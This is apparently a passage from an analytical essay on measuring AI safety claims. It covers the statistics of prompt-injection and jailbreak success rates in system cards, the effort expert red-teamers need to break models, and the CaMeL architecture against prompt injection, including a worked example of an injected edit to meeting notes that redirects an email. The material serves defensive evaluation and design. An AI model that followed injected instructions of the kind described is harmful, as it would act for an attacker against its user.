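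The tables in this part of the card include no confidence intervals, although according to their captions, the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error. The intervals would often be wide. In a test of models operating a computer through its graphical interface, the attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. Counted by scenario, that is two successes out of 14, with a 95% interval from 2% to 43%. VentureBeat reported that for the older Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on a graphical interface had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14. If they come from 14 scenarios, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

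A developer can also word a result as the outcome of a search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarizes the tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards this way: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This wording leaves open the possibility that such a jailbreak exists. How much the result should reassure a reader depends on who searched, for how long and with what access.

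### Evidence for stronger claims

Adaptive tests can support claims about attackers who revise their prompts, but only for searches like the ones the testers ran. Testers can also keep going until an attack works and report how much effort it took. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks that unlock many harmful requests, Davies reported that expert testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed had risen for some models from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Reporting that experts needed seven hours is more useful than reporting that they failed, because the time measures the defense and doesn't depend on when the testers gave up.

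Dijkstra responded to the limits of testing by reasoning from a program's structure. Nobody can check every multiplication a machine might perform, but someone who understands how the machine works can show that it must get them all right. This kind of reasoning is possible for the ordinary software around a large language model, but not yet for the model itself.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system built on this idea. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't call tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs. A conventional software interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of security rules before every tool call.

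Suppose a user asks the agent to send a document to the address in some meeting notes, and an attacker has edited the notes. The attacker can't add a step such as deleting files, because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The attacker can still change the address, but a rule that lets the agent send the document only to people who already have access to it would stop that too. This argument holds for every possible wording of the injection, including one refined over a million attempts, which no test on a fixed corpus could show.

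CaMeL's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The user's request has to be trustworthy, so CaMeL offers no protection against jailbreaks. The interpreter must be free of relevant bugs and must label the origin of each value correctly. Someone also has to write rules strict enough to stop attacks without triggering so many approval prompts that the user stops reading them. Testing is still useful because a successful attack would show that one of these assumptions had failed.

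Defenses can make agents much less useful. In Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, agents completed less than half as many user tasks with CaMeL as without it, and in *AgentDyn*, agents with CaMeL completed none. Progent's rules can change, which makes an agent more useful but gives an attacker a chance to influence the rules.

Even a perfect version of CaMeL would restrict only what the agent does. If a user asks for a summary of an email and an injected sentence makes the summary false, the attacker has misled the user although the agent broke no rule.
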